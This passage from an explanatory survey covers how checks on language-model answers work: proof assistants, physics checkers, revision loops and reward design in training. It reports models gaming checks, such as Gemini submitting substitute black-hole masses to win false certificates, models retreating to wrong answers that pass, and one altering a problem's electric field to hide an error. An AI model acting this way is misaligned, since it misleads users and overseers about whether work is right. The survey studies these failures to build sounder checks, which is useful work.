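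When a verified answer disagreed with the reference answer, Raza and Milic-Frayling concluded that the reference was wrong. They confirmed this for the law school problems by checking the original test's answers. But those problems yielded only about 50 verified answers, and a method that errs 5% of the time would get all 50 right about one time in 13.

This precision comes with a very high false alarm rate. By the original labels, about 71% of the right answers to the law school problems failed verification, and an unverified answer still had a 65% chance of being right. A pass is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a failure is mostly a reason to check the answer again. In a sample of failures, the translation alone was wrong in 53% of cases, the example alone in 10%, and both in 23%. In the rest, the program was badly formed.

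The method works because translating a concrete case is easier than translating a general rule, and mistakes in the two seldom match. With the weaker GPT-3.5, coverage ranged from zero to 16%, but precision stayed at about 95% or higher wherever any answers passed. Five wrong answers did get through:

- In two cases the examples were too few. One translation treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and neither example involved someone who was nice but not kind.
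- In two cases the model had added conditions that the problem didn't contain. The examples test whether each condition matches its description, and not whether it belongs in the problem.
- In one case the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the condition and the example.

In the last case, the answer and the check contained the same mistake, as happened when a model based its assertions on its own misreading. This was rare here, perhaps because the model only had to restate short conditions already in the text.

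### Computing the quantity instead of accepting it

A correct checker can still certify the wrong thing if the model controls what goes into it. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, demonstrate this with pairs of orbiting black holes. The *chirp mass* of a pair, which governs how its gravitational-wave signal changes, is

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

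Suppose a user says that two black holes have fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun and asks the system to verify that their chirp mass is 50. The true value is 28.1, so the system should refuse. But if the checker accepts two masses and a claimed chirp mass from the model, the model can submit two masses of 57.4. Their chirp mass is 50, so the checker issues a certificate that is physically correct but describes a different pair of black holes.

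Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a false certificate this way in 10 of 15 attempts across three such goals, and in 6 of 15 with more random sampling.

Vyas and Stoev's remedy divides the quantities into three groups. The system reads the quantities that the goal fixes, here the two masses, and the model can't change them. The model chooses the values that the goal leaves open, such as the resistance in a filter circuit. The program computes the certified quantity from the fixed and chosen values, and the model can't write it. If a design fails, the program reports which law the design violates and by how much, and the model can try again. The system ends by certifying a design, declaring the goal impossible, or reporting that it can't tell.

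This system issued no false certificates in 80 attempts on impossible goals. The attempts used two different models and covered drones, DNA, black holes, electrical filters and drug particles. This result is more a test of the software than a statistical estimate, because the design gives the model no way to substitute the masses.

Even with the strict check, the system certified valid designs for 44 of 50 solvable goals, while the same model without the physics program produced valid designs for 26. Two of the six failures were timeouts. In three others the model stopped without a verdict, and in one it wrongly declared the goal impossible. However, the model working alone could not revise its designs after seeing what was wrong with them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate. Vyas and Stoev also wrote all the goals, and they work for the company that funded the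 study.

The checks protect the user only if the system has the right inputs. If it misreads a mass of 36 as 63 in the user's request, it will certify the wrong pair of masses. A certificate also covers only the equations in the program, so a drug particle that satisfies the standard theory of how particles clump may still fail in the laboratory, where forces outside that theory can matter. The language model contributes little when a formula can be solved directly. A short program without a language model met all 14 targets that the researchers tried for filters and chirp masses.

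### Proof checkers and the statements they prove

The strongest checkers are proof assistants such as Lean. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An accepted proof establishes the theorem as written, regardless of how the model found the proof, while a rejection shows only that this particular proof doesn't work.

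Writing such proofs used to take enormous effort. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that the formal proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, took almost five years. Language models have made both the proofs and the translation into formal language much less work. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem matches the intended one.

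The claim that every odd number above 5 is the sum of two primes is false. It fails for 11, because one of the two numbers would have to be 2 and the other 9, which isn't prime. The formal version should state that for every odd n above 5 there are numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime *and* n = p + q. Suppose a model writes instead that there are numbers p and q such that *if* both are prime, *then* n = p + q. This is true for every n, because p and q can both be 4, which isn't prime, so the condition isn't met. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader would think it had confirmed the original claim.

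Questions cause a further difficulty because Lean proves statements. As *Sage* (2026) explains, turning an open question into a theorem generally means including a proposed answer in the theorem. A model asked to find every number whose square is 4 could prove that 2 is such a number and omit −2.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, November 2026) presents a method that addresses this risk, and its own proofs illustrate the risk. The method allows a translation to differ from the intended statement. A formula is *sufficient* if the intended statement is true whenever the formula is, and *necessary* if the formula is true whenever the statement is. If a user wants x to be positive, x > 5 is sufficient, x ≥ 0 is necessary, and x > 0 is both. As a check on a model's output, x > 5 would flag every wrong value but also some right ones, while x ≥ 0 would pass every right value but also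 zero.

In this method, language models propose many formulas, and a solver arranges them by logical strength. A search then looks for the weakest sufficient formulas and the strongest necessary ones. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs about the method in Lean. But when the intended statement is in ordinary language, a language model has to decide whether it implies a given formula, and the proofs can't guarantee that the model decides correctly.

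In some areas of physics, proof assistants don't yet have a formal statement to prove. Seiberg duality, for example, holds that certain pairs of different particle theories describe the same physics at low energies. According to *DualityCert* (2026), no known proof assistant formalises this claim, and the original evidence for it was a series of consistency checks. *DualityCert* therefore automates four families of such checks, including whether certain quantities match between the two theories. Failing any of these checks rules out a proposed pair, but passing them all doesn't prove that the pair is dual.

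## Revising an answer after a failed check

When an answer fails a check, the software can send the failure back to the model and ask for a new answer. A *revision loop* repeats this until an answer passes or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds. The model may correct its mistake, or it may make a *retreat*, a revision that passes the check but is still wrong. Rushdi saw something similar when models asked to preserve a conserved quantity did so with the wrong dynamics. A retreat is impossible if only right answers can pass, as with the programs that checked Blocksworld plans, but many wrong answers can pass most physical checks.

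### Checking claims about materials

In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied revision using questions about laboratory data, such as where a peak lies in a plot. They wrote six checkers, including one that tests claims about X-ray diffraction.

A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which appear as peaks in a plot. Bragg's law relates the angle of a peak to the distance d between layers of atoms:

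λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, and the instrument records the angle 2θ. Silicon has layers 0.3136 nanometres apart, so X-rays with a wavelength of 0.1541 nanometres produce a peak at 28.4°. If a model reads this peak as 30°, the implied spacing is 0.298 nanometres, which silicon doesn't have. The checker accepts a claimed angle if the material's reference pattern has a peak within 0.5°, so it would flag 30° but pass 28.7°.

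Three other checkers work as follows:

- *Scale bars.* If a 100-nanometre bar spans 200 pixels of a microscope image, an image 1,000 pixels wide shows 500 nanometres, and nothing in it can be 10 micrometres across. The checker flags only features larger than the whole image. A model that reports a 40-nanometre particle as 400 nanometres would pass.
- *Raman peaks.* A Raman spectrum shows how strongly a material scatters laser light at different shifts in frequency, measured in cm⁻¹. The checker accepts a claimed peak if the measured curve has a local maximum within 5 cm⁻¹ that stands out enough from its surroundings.
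- *Stability.* A crystal is unstable if its atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds. The checker looks up the energy difference in the Materials Project, a database of computed properties, and accepts "stable" if it is at most 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The database's own label is stricter, and the two standards disagreed on 19% of 3,000 materials.

The last two checkers compare claims about band gaps and magnetisation with the same database.

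All six checks need data about the particular item, such as its measured curve. A program with that curve could find the peaks itself, so the experiment is more useful as a test of revision than as a way to read plots. Kurban and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the checks' verdicts when such data are missing.

The researchers tested the checkers by planting false claims in real data, and the checkers caught all of them. A person then reviewed flagged claims from two models.

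| Checker | Flagged claims reviewed | Confirmed as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction peaks | 101 | 77.2% |
| Scale bars | 105 | 88.6% |
| Raman peaks | 495 | 92.7% |
| Stability | 107 | 95.3% |
| Band gap | 114 | 94.7% |
| Magnetisation | 115 | 92.2% |

Most of the mistaken flags came from tight tolerances. Of the 23 diffraction flags that the reviewer rejected, 16 were for claims within 1° of a real peak. The first checker for Raman peaks reached only 72.8% in the audit, so the researchers rewrote and improved it.

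These percentages measure how far to trust a failed check, but they are little help in judging a pass, because the reviewer looked only at flagged claims. The planted errors don't establish how reliable a pass is either, because a claim can be wrong without violating the condition the checker tests.

### The loop and its controls

In simplified form, the revision loop looks like this:

```
rules = extract_constraints(data)
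answer = ask(data, question, rules)
for round in [1, 2]:
    failures = run_checkers(answer, rules)
    if failures == []:
        break
    answer = revise(data, question, rules, answer, failures)
return answer, run_checkers(answer, rules)
```

The first line lists the physical conditions that apply, and the second prompts the model for an answer that takes them into account. In each round, the software extracts the claims from the answer and runs the checkers. If nothing fails, "break" ends the loop. Otherwise, the model receives its previous answer along with the failures and writes a new one. The last line returns the final answer with any remaining failures.

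Kurban and colleagues used the loop only for diffraction and Raman peaks. A message about a scale bar would have contained the conversion factor that the model was supposed to work out. If the question is yes-or-no, such as one about stability, a failed check reveals the answer.

The study had two controls without checkers. In one, the researchers told the models to double-check their answers, and in the other they only asked them to reconsider. The first three columns of numbers below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them.

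| Condition | Passed before → after | Failing answers fixed | Passing answers broken | Share of failing answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.8% → 43.9% | 16 | 0 | 15% |
| Loop, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 52.1% → 63.2% | 13 | 0 | 23% |
| Loop, GPT-4o | 43.4% → 59.3% | 18 | 0 | 28% |
| Loop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% → 63.9% | 42 | 0 | 42% |
| Control, double-check | 34.9% → 33.9% | 29 | 34 | 8% |
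| Control, reconsider | 35.8% → 34.2% | 15 | 24 | 4% |

Kurban and colleagues present the absence of broken answers as a finding, but it follows from the code, because the loop ends before the model can change an answer that passes at the start. In the controls, the model could revise every answer, even those that already passed. If the software had protected passing answers there too, the controls would have gained about 5 and 3 percentage points instead of losing 1 or 2. The design also makes the significance test easy to pass, since six fixes are enough for a significant result at the usual 5% level when no answer can get worse.

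The loop still does better when compared on the number of fixes, which is a fairer measure. Across the four models, it fixed 89 of 323 failing answers, or 28%, compared with 8% and 4% in the controls.

Extra attempts alone don't explain this. In a separate sample, the researchers drew three independent answers to each question. A random one passed 36.3% of the time, and at least one of the three passed 41.9% of the time. When one answer failed, at least one of the other two passed only about 9% of the time. A model that misreads a plot will probably misread it the same way again, whereas a failed check gives it a reason to try another value. A control in which the software reports only that the answer is wrong would show whether the physical explanation helps.

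### Correction or retreat?

Kurban and colleagues measured how many of the final answers were right by applying a stricter standard, which required a claim to lie within 0.1° of a true diffraction peak or 2 cm⁻¹ of a true Raman peak. Only 29.8% of the diffraction answers and 9.9% of the Raman answers met it, far fewer than passed the checkers. Every revised answer still contained a claim, so the models did not pass by leaving it out. The researchers conclude that most of the gain came from models retreating to claims that passed the checkers but were not correct.

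The figures don't establish that, because they cover all 545 final answers, not just the 89 that the loop fixed. They amount to 104 right answers, 75 on diffraction and 29 on Raman spectra. Revision could have made all 89 fixed answers right, with another 15 right from the start, or it could have made none of them right, with all 104 right from the start. The first case is possible only if between 14 and 29 of the fixes were on Raman spectra.

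First answers, before any revision, also often pass the checker but are wrong. In a separate sample of first answers, one model made 62 claims about diffraction peaks, and 36 of them passed the checker but did not meet the 0.1° standard.

Establishing retreat would require knowing how accurate the 89 fixed answers were before and after revision. Their accuracy before revision should be close to zero, since a claim more than 0.5° from every peak is also more than 0.1° away. If 10% of the 89 were right after revision, most of the gain would be retreat, and if 80% were, most of it would be correction. The accuracy of the 222 answers that passed at the first attempt would also be useful. If only 10% of those were right too, a fixed answer would be as trustworthy as any other answer that passed.

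The distance to the nearest peak also matters. A model that revises its reading of the silicon peak from 30° to 28.7° still fails the strict standard, but it has reduced its error from 1.6° to 0.3°.

Software should at least record whether an answer passed on the first attempt or only after revision. Suppose that in the earlier units-check example, the model revises the 212 failing answers until they all pass, and 30% of them are then right. The number of right answers rises from 600 to about 652, but the share of passing answers that are right falls from 75% to 65%.

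### Changing the problem to fit the answer

A model can also backtrack within a single solution, without an outside checker. Yang and colleagues describe a problem in which a spring pushes a ball of mass m along a smooth horizontal surface from A to B. The ball passes B at a speed of √(gR), then climbs a smooth quarter-circle of radius R to a point O. An electric field pushes the ball upwards and sideways, with a force of mg in each direction. The task is to find the ball's speed at O.

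The ball moves a distance R upwards and R sideways on its way from B to O. The field does 2mgR of work on it and gravity does −mgR, so its kinetic energy grows by mgR. Its squared speed is gR at B, so it is 3gR at O.

The researchers present one faulty solution as representative. In it, the model wrote that B is higher than A by R, although the surface between them is horizontal. It then used a wrong energy equation and got −gR for the square of the speed. No real speed has a negative square, so the model had good evidence of a mistake. It set the electric field to zero, which made the contradiction disappear, without going back to correct the false height.

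This change creates a different problem, which is impossible because without the field, the ball has only half the energy it needs to climb from B to O.

The rule that a squared speed can't be negative is a weak check, because any positive number satisfies it. In another faulty solution, the model concluded that the ball's speed doesn't change because the upward electric force cancels gravity. It left out the work done by the sideways force. Its answer, √(gR), passes the sign check, but comparing the gain in kinetic energy with mgR shows the error, because a constant speed implies zero gain.

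The energy comparison works only if the field keeps its true value, so the software should read the field and the heights from the problem itself, as Vyas and Stoev's system did with the black holes' masses.

### Counterexamples for faulty programs

There is better evidence that revision makes programs right. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, divided the work between a generator, which writes the program, and a tester, which looks for failures. Both are language models, and the same model can play both parts. After the generator writes its first program, each round has four steps:

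1. The tester writes five properties that the program should have, in the form of assertions. The software discards any that contradict the worked examples in the problem.
2. The tester writes 64 inputs, and the software runs the program on them with the assertions inserted.
3. From the inputs that violate a property, the software picks the one with the fewest tokens.
4. The generator receives that input, the program's output and the violated property, and revises the program.

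The loop runs for at most five rounds. The final program then counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the loop never uses.

Suppose a program should list the prime factors of a number, but lists each factor only once. For 360 it returns 2, 3 and 5, and for 4 it returns just 2. The factors should multiply to the original number. Both outputs violate this property, but the fault is easier to see with 4, because 2 is obviously not 4.

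The generator could fall back on returning the original number as its only factor. A second property, that every factor is prime, rules this out for 4. Together, the two properties allow only one list of factors for each number, apart from the order, so a program that satisfies both on an input has factored it correctly.

All six models improved on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, by 7.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 63.1% to 75.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-32B from 64.4% to 76.5%. Other kinds of feedback can produce much of this gain. The best competing method tested scored 1.5 to 3.6 points below PGS, depending on the model.

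He and colleagues also break down the failures. At first, the same 64.4% of programs were correct, and 25.3% ran but gave wrong answers. With the assertions inserted, about half of these wrong programs stopped with an assertion error instead, so the properties had a detection power of about 0.5. After revision, assertion errors fell to 6.4% and correct programs rose to 74.5%.

Correction was clearly the main effect, because failures other than assertion errors fell from about 23% to 19% in total. They would have risen if the generator had mostly turned assertion errors into undetected wrong answers, though this may still have happened in some programs.

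Better checks can't remove every failure, because the generator must also be able to repair the program. When He et al. gave DeepSeek-R1-32B feedback from the hidden tests themselves, it repaired only 40.8% of the LiveCodeBench programs that had failed. It repaired about 34% with feedback from the tester's properties and 17.4% with ordinary test feedback. The properties therefore provided most of the improvement over ordinary feedback that the hidden tests did.

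The wording of the feedback mattered as well. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of programs were right at first. One revision based on the failing input and its expected output raised this to 32.0%, while describing the same failure as a violated property raised it to 36.2%. Feedback that states a general rule may make the generator less likely to patch the program for one input.

Wrong properties reduce the benefit. In a step-by-step comparison, adding the tester's properties raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and discarding those that contradicted the worked examples added another 3.1. Short inputs added 2.8 points in the same comparison, but the starting point of 64.4% is also the model's score with no feedback, so that gain probably includes the benefit of receiving any feedback.

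### A second model as inspector

The check in a revision loop can also be a language model. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* for programs that predict the stress in a material, such as rubber or brain tissue, from how much it stretches or shears. One model, the Creator, writes the program. Another, the Inspector, reads the code and decides whether it satisfies nine physical constraints, giving a reason for each verdict. The Creator revises the program until the Inspector approves all nine.

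For example, stretching a material and returning it to its original shape must not create energy. Rotating the whole specimen must not change its stored energy, and an undeformed specimen must have no stress.

Tacke and colleagues then tested the approved programs numerically on many deformations and rotations. The loop did not use these tests in the main experiment, so they independently check how reliable the Inspector's approval was. With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 90% without an Inspector to 95% with one. With Kimi K2.5, an open model, it rose from 47% to 60%, so 40% of the programs that Kimi K2.5 approved still violated a constraint.

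One of the nine tests requires the stored energy to grow without limit as the volume approaches zero or infinity. All the materials in the study keep a constant volume, so the test passes every program without calculating anything.

A revised program could also satisfy all nine constraints by predicting zero energy and zero stress for every deformation, but it would be useless for predicting how rubber behaves. The loop guards against this by also showing the Creator how well the program fits the measurements, and the software selects the most accurate of three approved versions. The resulting programs were about as accurate as those designed by experts, or better.

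Since the numerical tests are ordinary programs, a revision loop could run them directly. The researchers mostly kept them out of the loop because they wanted to measure what the language models understood. People building a practical system have less reason to leave the tests out, but if they include them, they need other evidence to judge the revised programs.

### Withholding claims that fail

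The software can delete the claims that fail and deliver the rest, instead of asking the model for a new answer. The remaining claims stay as the model first wrote them, so the model can't weaken or withdraw them, but the answer is less complete.

Many checks give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that chooses one with a guarantee. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024, and Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extended it to scientific reasoning. For a target of 90%, the basic method works like this:

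1. Collect some answers for calibration, say 99. Split each into separate claims and give every claim a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. Have experts mark the wrong claims. For each answer, find the highest cut-off at which all the claims that score below it are right.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs and take the tenth lowest.
4. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score below this cut-off.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest safe cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 10% chance of falling below the tenth lowest of the other 99, so there is a 90% chance that every claim the software keeps is right.

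Deleting claims one at a time can break an argument. Suppose a model states a wrong formula for the period of a pendulum and then uses it to calculate the period. If the software deletes only the formula, the calculated period is left without support. Mo and colleagues therefore build a graph of which claims depend on which, following earlier work by Maxon Rubin-Toles and others. The software keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on.

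The method guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, all the remaining claims are correct and each follows from the question, established science or earlier claims. This probability is an average over questions, so the method can fail more often on hard ones. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the remaining claims are relevant or answer the question, so even an empty answer would satisfy it. The share of claims kept is therefore as important as the guarantee. At a target of 90%, the method kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for methods that ignored the dependencies between claims.

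The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The calibration answers and the new answer must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This fails if the user moves to a new subject or a newer model.
- The experts' labels must be right.
- The same fixed procedure must build the dependency graph for every answer, and the graph must capture what each claim really depends on.
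- A claim that follows from some correct statements must still follow when the software adds more correct statements.

Mo and colleagues combine withholding with revision. Their system writes a solution one step at a time and scores each step using rules for known physical errors, a language model's judgement and a consistency test. If a step's risk is too high, the system discards it and writes a new one from the steps already accepted. For example, it would replace a claim that the normal force does work on a block sliding down a fixed slope. Because the system keeps trying until a step passes, retreat becomes possible again. The guarantee can still hold only if the calibration answers went through the same rewriting and the experts labelled the final versions.

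On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, Mo and colleagues report 50.1% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, and an increase in the share of scientifically valid output from 76.8% to 91.7%. These gains are hard to attribute to the method because the system runs on a different model, Doubao, and the table of results with the system's parts removed one by one uses GPT-4's figures as the starting point.

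The full guarantee also seems to lower performance slightly. In that table, a version with the step-by-step checks but no dependency graph reached 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity, slightly better than the full system on both measures. But without the graph, the guarantee no longer covers whether the remaining claims support one another.

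## Rewarding a model in training for passing checks

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas a revision loop only changes individual answers, so it can make the model more likely to pass the checks on its first attempt. It is also riskier, because if the model finds a way to pass a check with a wrong answer, training will make it do so more often.

Developers have put invariants into the reward in three main ways. Some add a bonus to the outcome reward when an answer passes a check, or subtract a penalty when it fails. Others use the check as a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails. Others run several tests and score the answer by the share it passes.

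The table applies each method to three formulas for the period of a one-metre pendulum. The bonus is 0.15 for the right units. The gate multiplies the result of the units check by a closeness score, which is 1 minus the relative error. The three tests check whether the units are right, whether the period grows with the length, and whether energy is conserved.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus units bonus | Units gate × closeness | Share of tests passed |
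|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g), right | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| π√(L/g), half the right value | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2π√(g/L), a frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus gives the second formula some reward just for having the right units. Passing the gate adds no reward, so the formula's 0.5 under the gate comes entirely from how close its number is.

Multiplying the outcome reward by the gate instead would change nothing in this table, because wrong answers already score zero and every right answer satisfies the invariant. The gate could only change the reward through false alarms, which would take it away from right answers. A gate on the final answer is therefore useful only when the score it multiplies gives partial credit.

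### Bonuses for format, units and conservation

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that reads text and images, on 2,268 physics problems. The model sampled 16 answers to each problem. One version of the training used only an outcome reward, which was 1 if the final answer was the right letter, an equivalent formula or a number within 1% of the reference, and 0 otherwise. The other version added four terms and clipped the total to between −1 and 1:

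- *Format.* An answer in a marked box earns 0.10.
- *Units.* A solution earns 0.15 if it contains at least one unit and the software recognises every unit it finds.
- *Symbolic form.* A solution earns 0.20 if the software can parse the top and bottom of at least one fraction in it.
- *Conservation.* An answer loses 0.25 if it violates an energy or momentum balance by more than 5%. This applies only to problems that come with an annotated balance.

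The second term doesn't compare any units, although Yang describes it as a test of dimensional consistency. A solution that gives a force as 42 seconds would earn the full 0.15, because "seconds" is a unit. The third term is just as easy to satisfy, since writing one-half as a fraction is enough. These two checks therefore test almost nothing. The fourth term does test a physical law, but it works much like a second comparison with the reference answer, because the software calculates the missing quantity from the annotated balance and compares the model's answer with it.

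The table shows accuracy on four open-ended tests after the same number of training steps. PhysOlym-A is a set of 500 olympiad problems that Yang assembled and screened for overlap with the training data.

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
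| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

Adding the terms lowered scores on three of the four tests, and on PhysReason it eliminated the whole gain from training. It raised scores on two multiple-choice tests by at most 0.6 percentage points.

However, Yang trained the version with the added terms only once. Yang trained the outcome-reward version three times with different random seeds, and those runs scored 32.2%, 43.1% and 43.4% on PhysReason, a wider spread than the 8.9-point gap in the table. The run with the added terms scored below all three on PhysReason, OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, which makes a real difference more likely. But if the two rewards were equally good, that run would still come last of the four on a given test a quarter of the time. The tests also aren't independent, because they all measure the same trained model.

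Yang left for later work the runs that remove one term at a time, so it isn't clear which term caused the damage. The format bonus was probably redundant. Yang inspected 30 problems that the model got right only after training with the outcome reward, and found that before this training the model had repeatedly failed to commit to a boxed answer. The outcome reward already corrects this, because an answer without a box scores zero.

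### Eight answers to one problem

Yang explains the result with an example of eight answers to a mechanics problem whose correct answer is 19.6 newtons. In the table, the "sum" column is the total of the terms for each answer, and the next column clips that total at 1. The last two columns give the advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. The figures in the last column are recalculated because Yang's, which differ slightly, don't follow from the scores.

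| Final answer | The solution contains | Sum | Clipped | Advantage, outcome reward | Advantage, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 | units and a fraction | 1.45 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 19.6 | units | 1.25 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 19.6 | a fraction | 1.30 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 19.6 | neither | 1.10 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | units and a fraction | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
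| 19.8 | units | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| 42.0 | a fraction | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| none | neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

The clipped scores have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.392. The first wrong answer therefore has an advantage of (0.45 − 0.625)/0.392, or −0.45.

Right answers already score 1, so clipping removes their bonuses and only wrong answers keep them. The answer of 19.8 comes from a small arithmetic slip and misses the 1% tolerance by only 0.004 newtons, but the bonuses cause training to discourage it about twice as strongly as a well-formatted 42.0, which is more than double the right value.

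The effect is worse when a group contains no right answers. If the four wrong answers were the whole group, the outcome reward would give all of them an advantage of zero. With the added terms, the well-formatted 42.0 would get +1.23, so training would encourage it, while 19.8 would get zero. Physics-R1's training filters out many such groups, but a training method that kept them would reward presentation on the problems that the model can't solve.

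The bonuses can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, because a wrong answer scores at most 0.45 and a right answer at least 0.85. A right answer scores below 1 only if it incurs the conservation penalty and contains neither a recognised unit nor a fraction. In training, the added terms changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of answers within groups, and 87% of these changes were among wrong answers. This supports Yang's explanation that the terms mostly rewarded the form of wrong answers, but it doesn't establish that rewarding form caused the lower scores.

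### A rubric that includes units and principles

A language model can judge units and physical principles more intelligently than a check against a list of recognised unit names can. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) tested this in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* on two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O 7B. They trained each model on 2,000 physics problems with images and tested it on 1,000 others, all from the PhyX collection.

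One reward combined the answer's format and correctness, with correctness judged by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The other used a rubric, for which the same model also judged whether the solution applied the right principle, stated the right unit and gave a valid derivation. The rubric weighted correctness at 0.50, the principle and the derivation at 0.15 each, the unit at 0.10 and the format at 0.08.

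| Model | Before training | Format and correctness | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.7% | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Molmo2-O 7B | 5.7% | 8.5% | 4.9% |

These are averages over three training runs. Claude Haiku 5.5, a judge from a different family, did the scoring so that the models couldn't benefit from having learned to write answers that gpt-oss-120b scores highly. The rubric made almost no difference for Gemma. Molmo did worse with the rubric, but those runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points) that one bad run could account for the gap. On the physics questions of another benchmark, MMMU, Molmo scored 7.3% after training with the rubric, down from 14.4% before training.

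Under the rubric, a wrong answer with the right principle, the right unit, a valid-looking derivation and the right format earns 0.48, about half as much as a perfect answer. The simpler reward also gives credit for format, but once every answer in a group has the required format, that credit is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages, which then depend only on correctness. The judge's verdicts on principles and derivations can keep varying throughout training, and any mistakes in them add noise.

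### Tests built from laws of physics

Xinye Yang and colleagues got much better results from a reward made mostly of checks. They trained models to write each solution in two parts, each with its own reward. The first part gives the problem's objects, the conditions that apply, the governing laws and a plan. The second sets out the calculation in pseudocode that mixes equations and plain instructions.

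To score the description, GPT-4o-mini converts it into a list of small facts and does the same for a reference description based on the problem's solution. One fact might be that conservation of energy determines the speed on a slope, and another that the energy equation assumes no friction. A program then matches the two lists, with help from the language model when the wording differs. If the reference has four facts and the model states five, three of which match, then three-fifths of the model's facts are right and it has found three-quarters of the reference's. The score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 0.67. The reward averages this score over three kinds of fact: which law applies to which quantity, which variable connects two equations, and which assumption an equation needs.

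To score the calculation, a small model translates the pseudocode into Python, and the software runs the code against tests built from the library of 147 law templates. Each solution gets about seven tests, and the reward is the share that pass. Some tests check invariants, such as conservation of energy. Others check that the steps of the calculation agree with one another. A third kind changes an input and reruns the program. For example, if a pendulum becomes 10% longer, its period should grow by about 4.9%.

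The full reward gives each of these scores a weight of 0.4 and the correctness of the final answers a weight of 0.2. A solution with wrong final answers can therefore earn up to 0.8, far more than in Physics-R1.

The next table shows the average share of sub-questions that two Qwen3-VL models answered correctly. PHYSICS is a set of university-level problems.

| Reward | 8B model, PhysReason | 8B model, PHYSICS | 4B model, PhysReason | 4B model, PHYSICS |
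|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 13.1% |
| Final answers only | 32.8% | 19.2% | 30.4% | 17.7% |
| Description and final answers | 44.0% | 25.1% | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Tests and final answers | 45.3% | 25.7% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| All three | 47.9% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 22.2% |

The full reward also did best on a third model, Gemma-3-12B, which scored 30.6% on PhysReason with the full reward and 22.5% with the outcome reward. Three runs of the 8B model with different seeds scored between 47.3% and 49.1%, so the large gap between the full reward and the outcome reward is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

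The evidence that a model needs both new rewards is weaker. Models trained with both scored 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than with the better of the two alone, but the test sets had only 120 and 99 problems. On the difficult problems in PhysReason, the 8B model scored 24.2% with the tests and 17.6% with the description, a difference of fewer than two problems out of about 25.

Models trained with the full reward also did better than those trained with the outcome reward on problems from other sources. After training on PhysReason, the 8B model scored 15.2% on olympiad physics with the full reward and 6.2% with the outcome reward. On the mathematics competition AIME 2026, it scored 56.7% and 46.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. When the researchers drew up to 100 answers to each PhysReason problem and kept the best, the model trained with the outcome reward fell behind the untrained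 model, while the model trained with the full reward stayed ahead. The outcome reward had apparently made the model repeat solutions it already favoured.

### What the tests add, and where they go wrong

The tests may have helped partly because they gave the model something to learn from more often. In 29.9% of the groups of eight answers, the outcome reward gave every answer the same score and so provided no training signal. With the tests, this share fell to 9.3%. In groups where every answer was wrong, 64.1% of the answers still got some credit from the tests.

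That credit is useful only if the tests are reliable. Yang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 15.8%, presumably the share of wrong solutions that passed the tests. Among solutions with correct answers, the tests fully rejected 4.9% and gave only partial credit to another 5.4%. Those last two figures exclude solutions whose translated code failed to run. These made up 11.8% of all solutions and also scored zero, so more correct solutions scored zero than the 4.9% suggests.

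Yang and colleagues describe one error of each kind. In the first, a model correctly solved a problem about a gas that goes through a cycle of compression and expansion. The model counted work done *on* the gas as positive, while the tests counted work done *by* the gas as positive. Both conventions are standard, but the solution failed four of the nine tests and scored 0.56.

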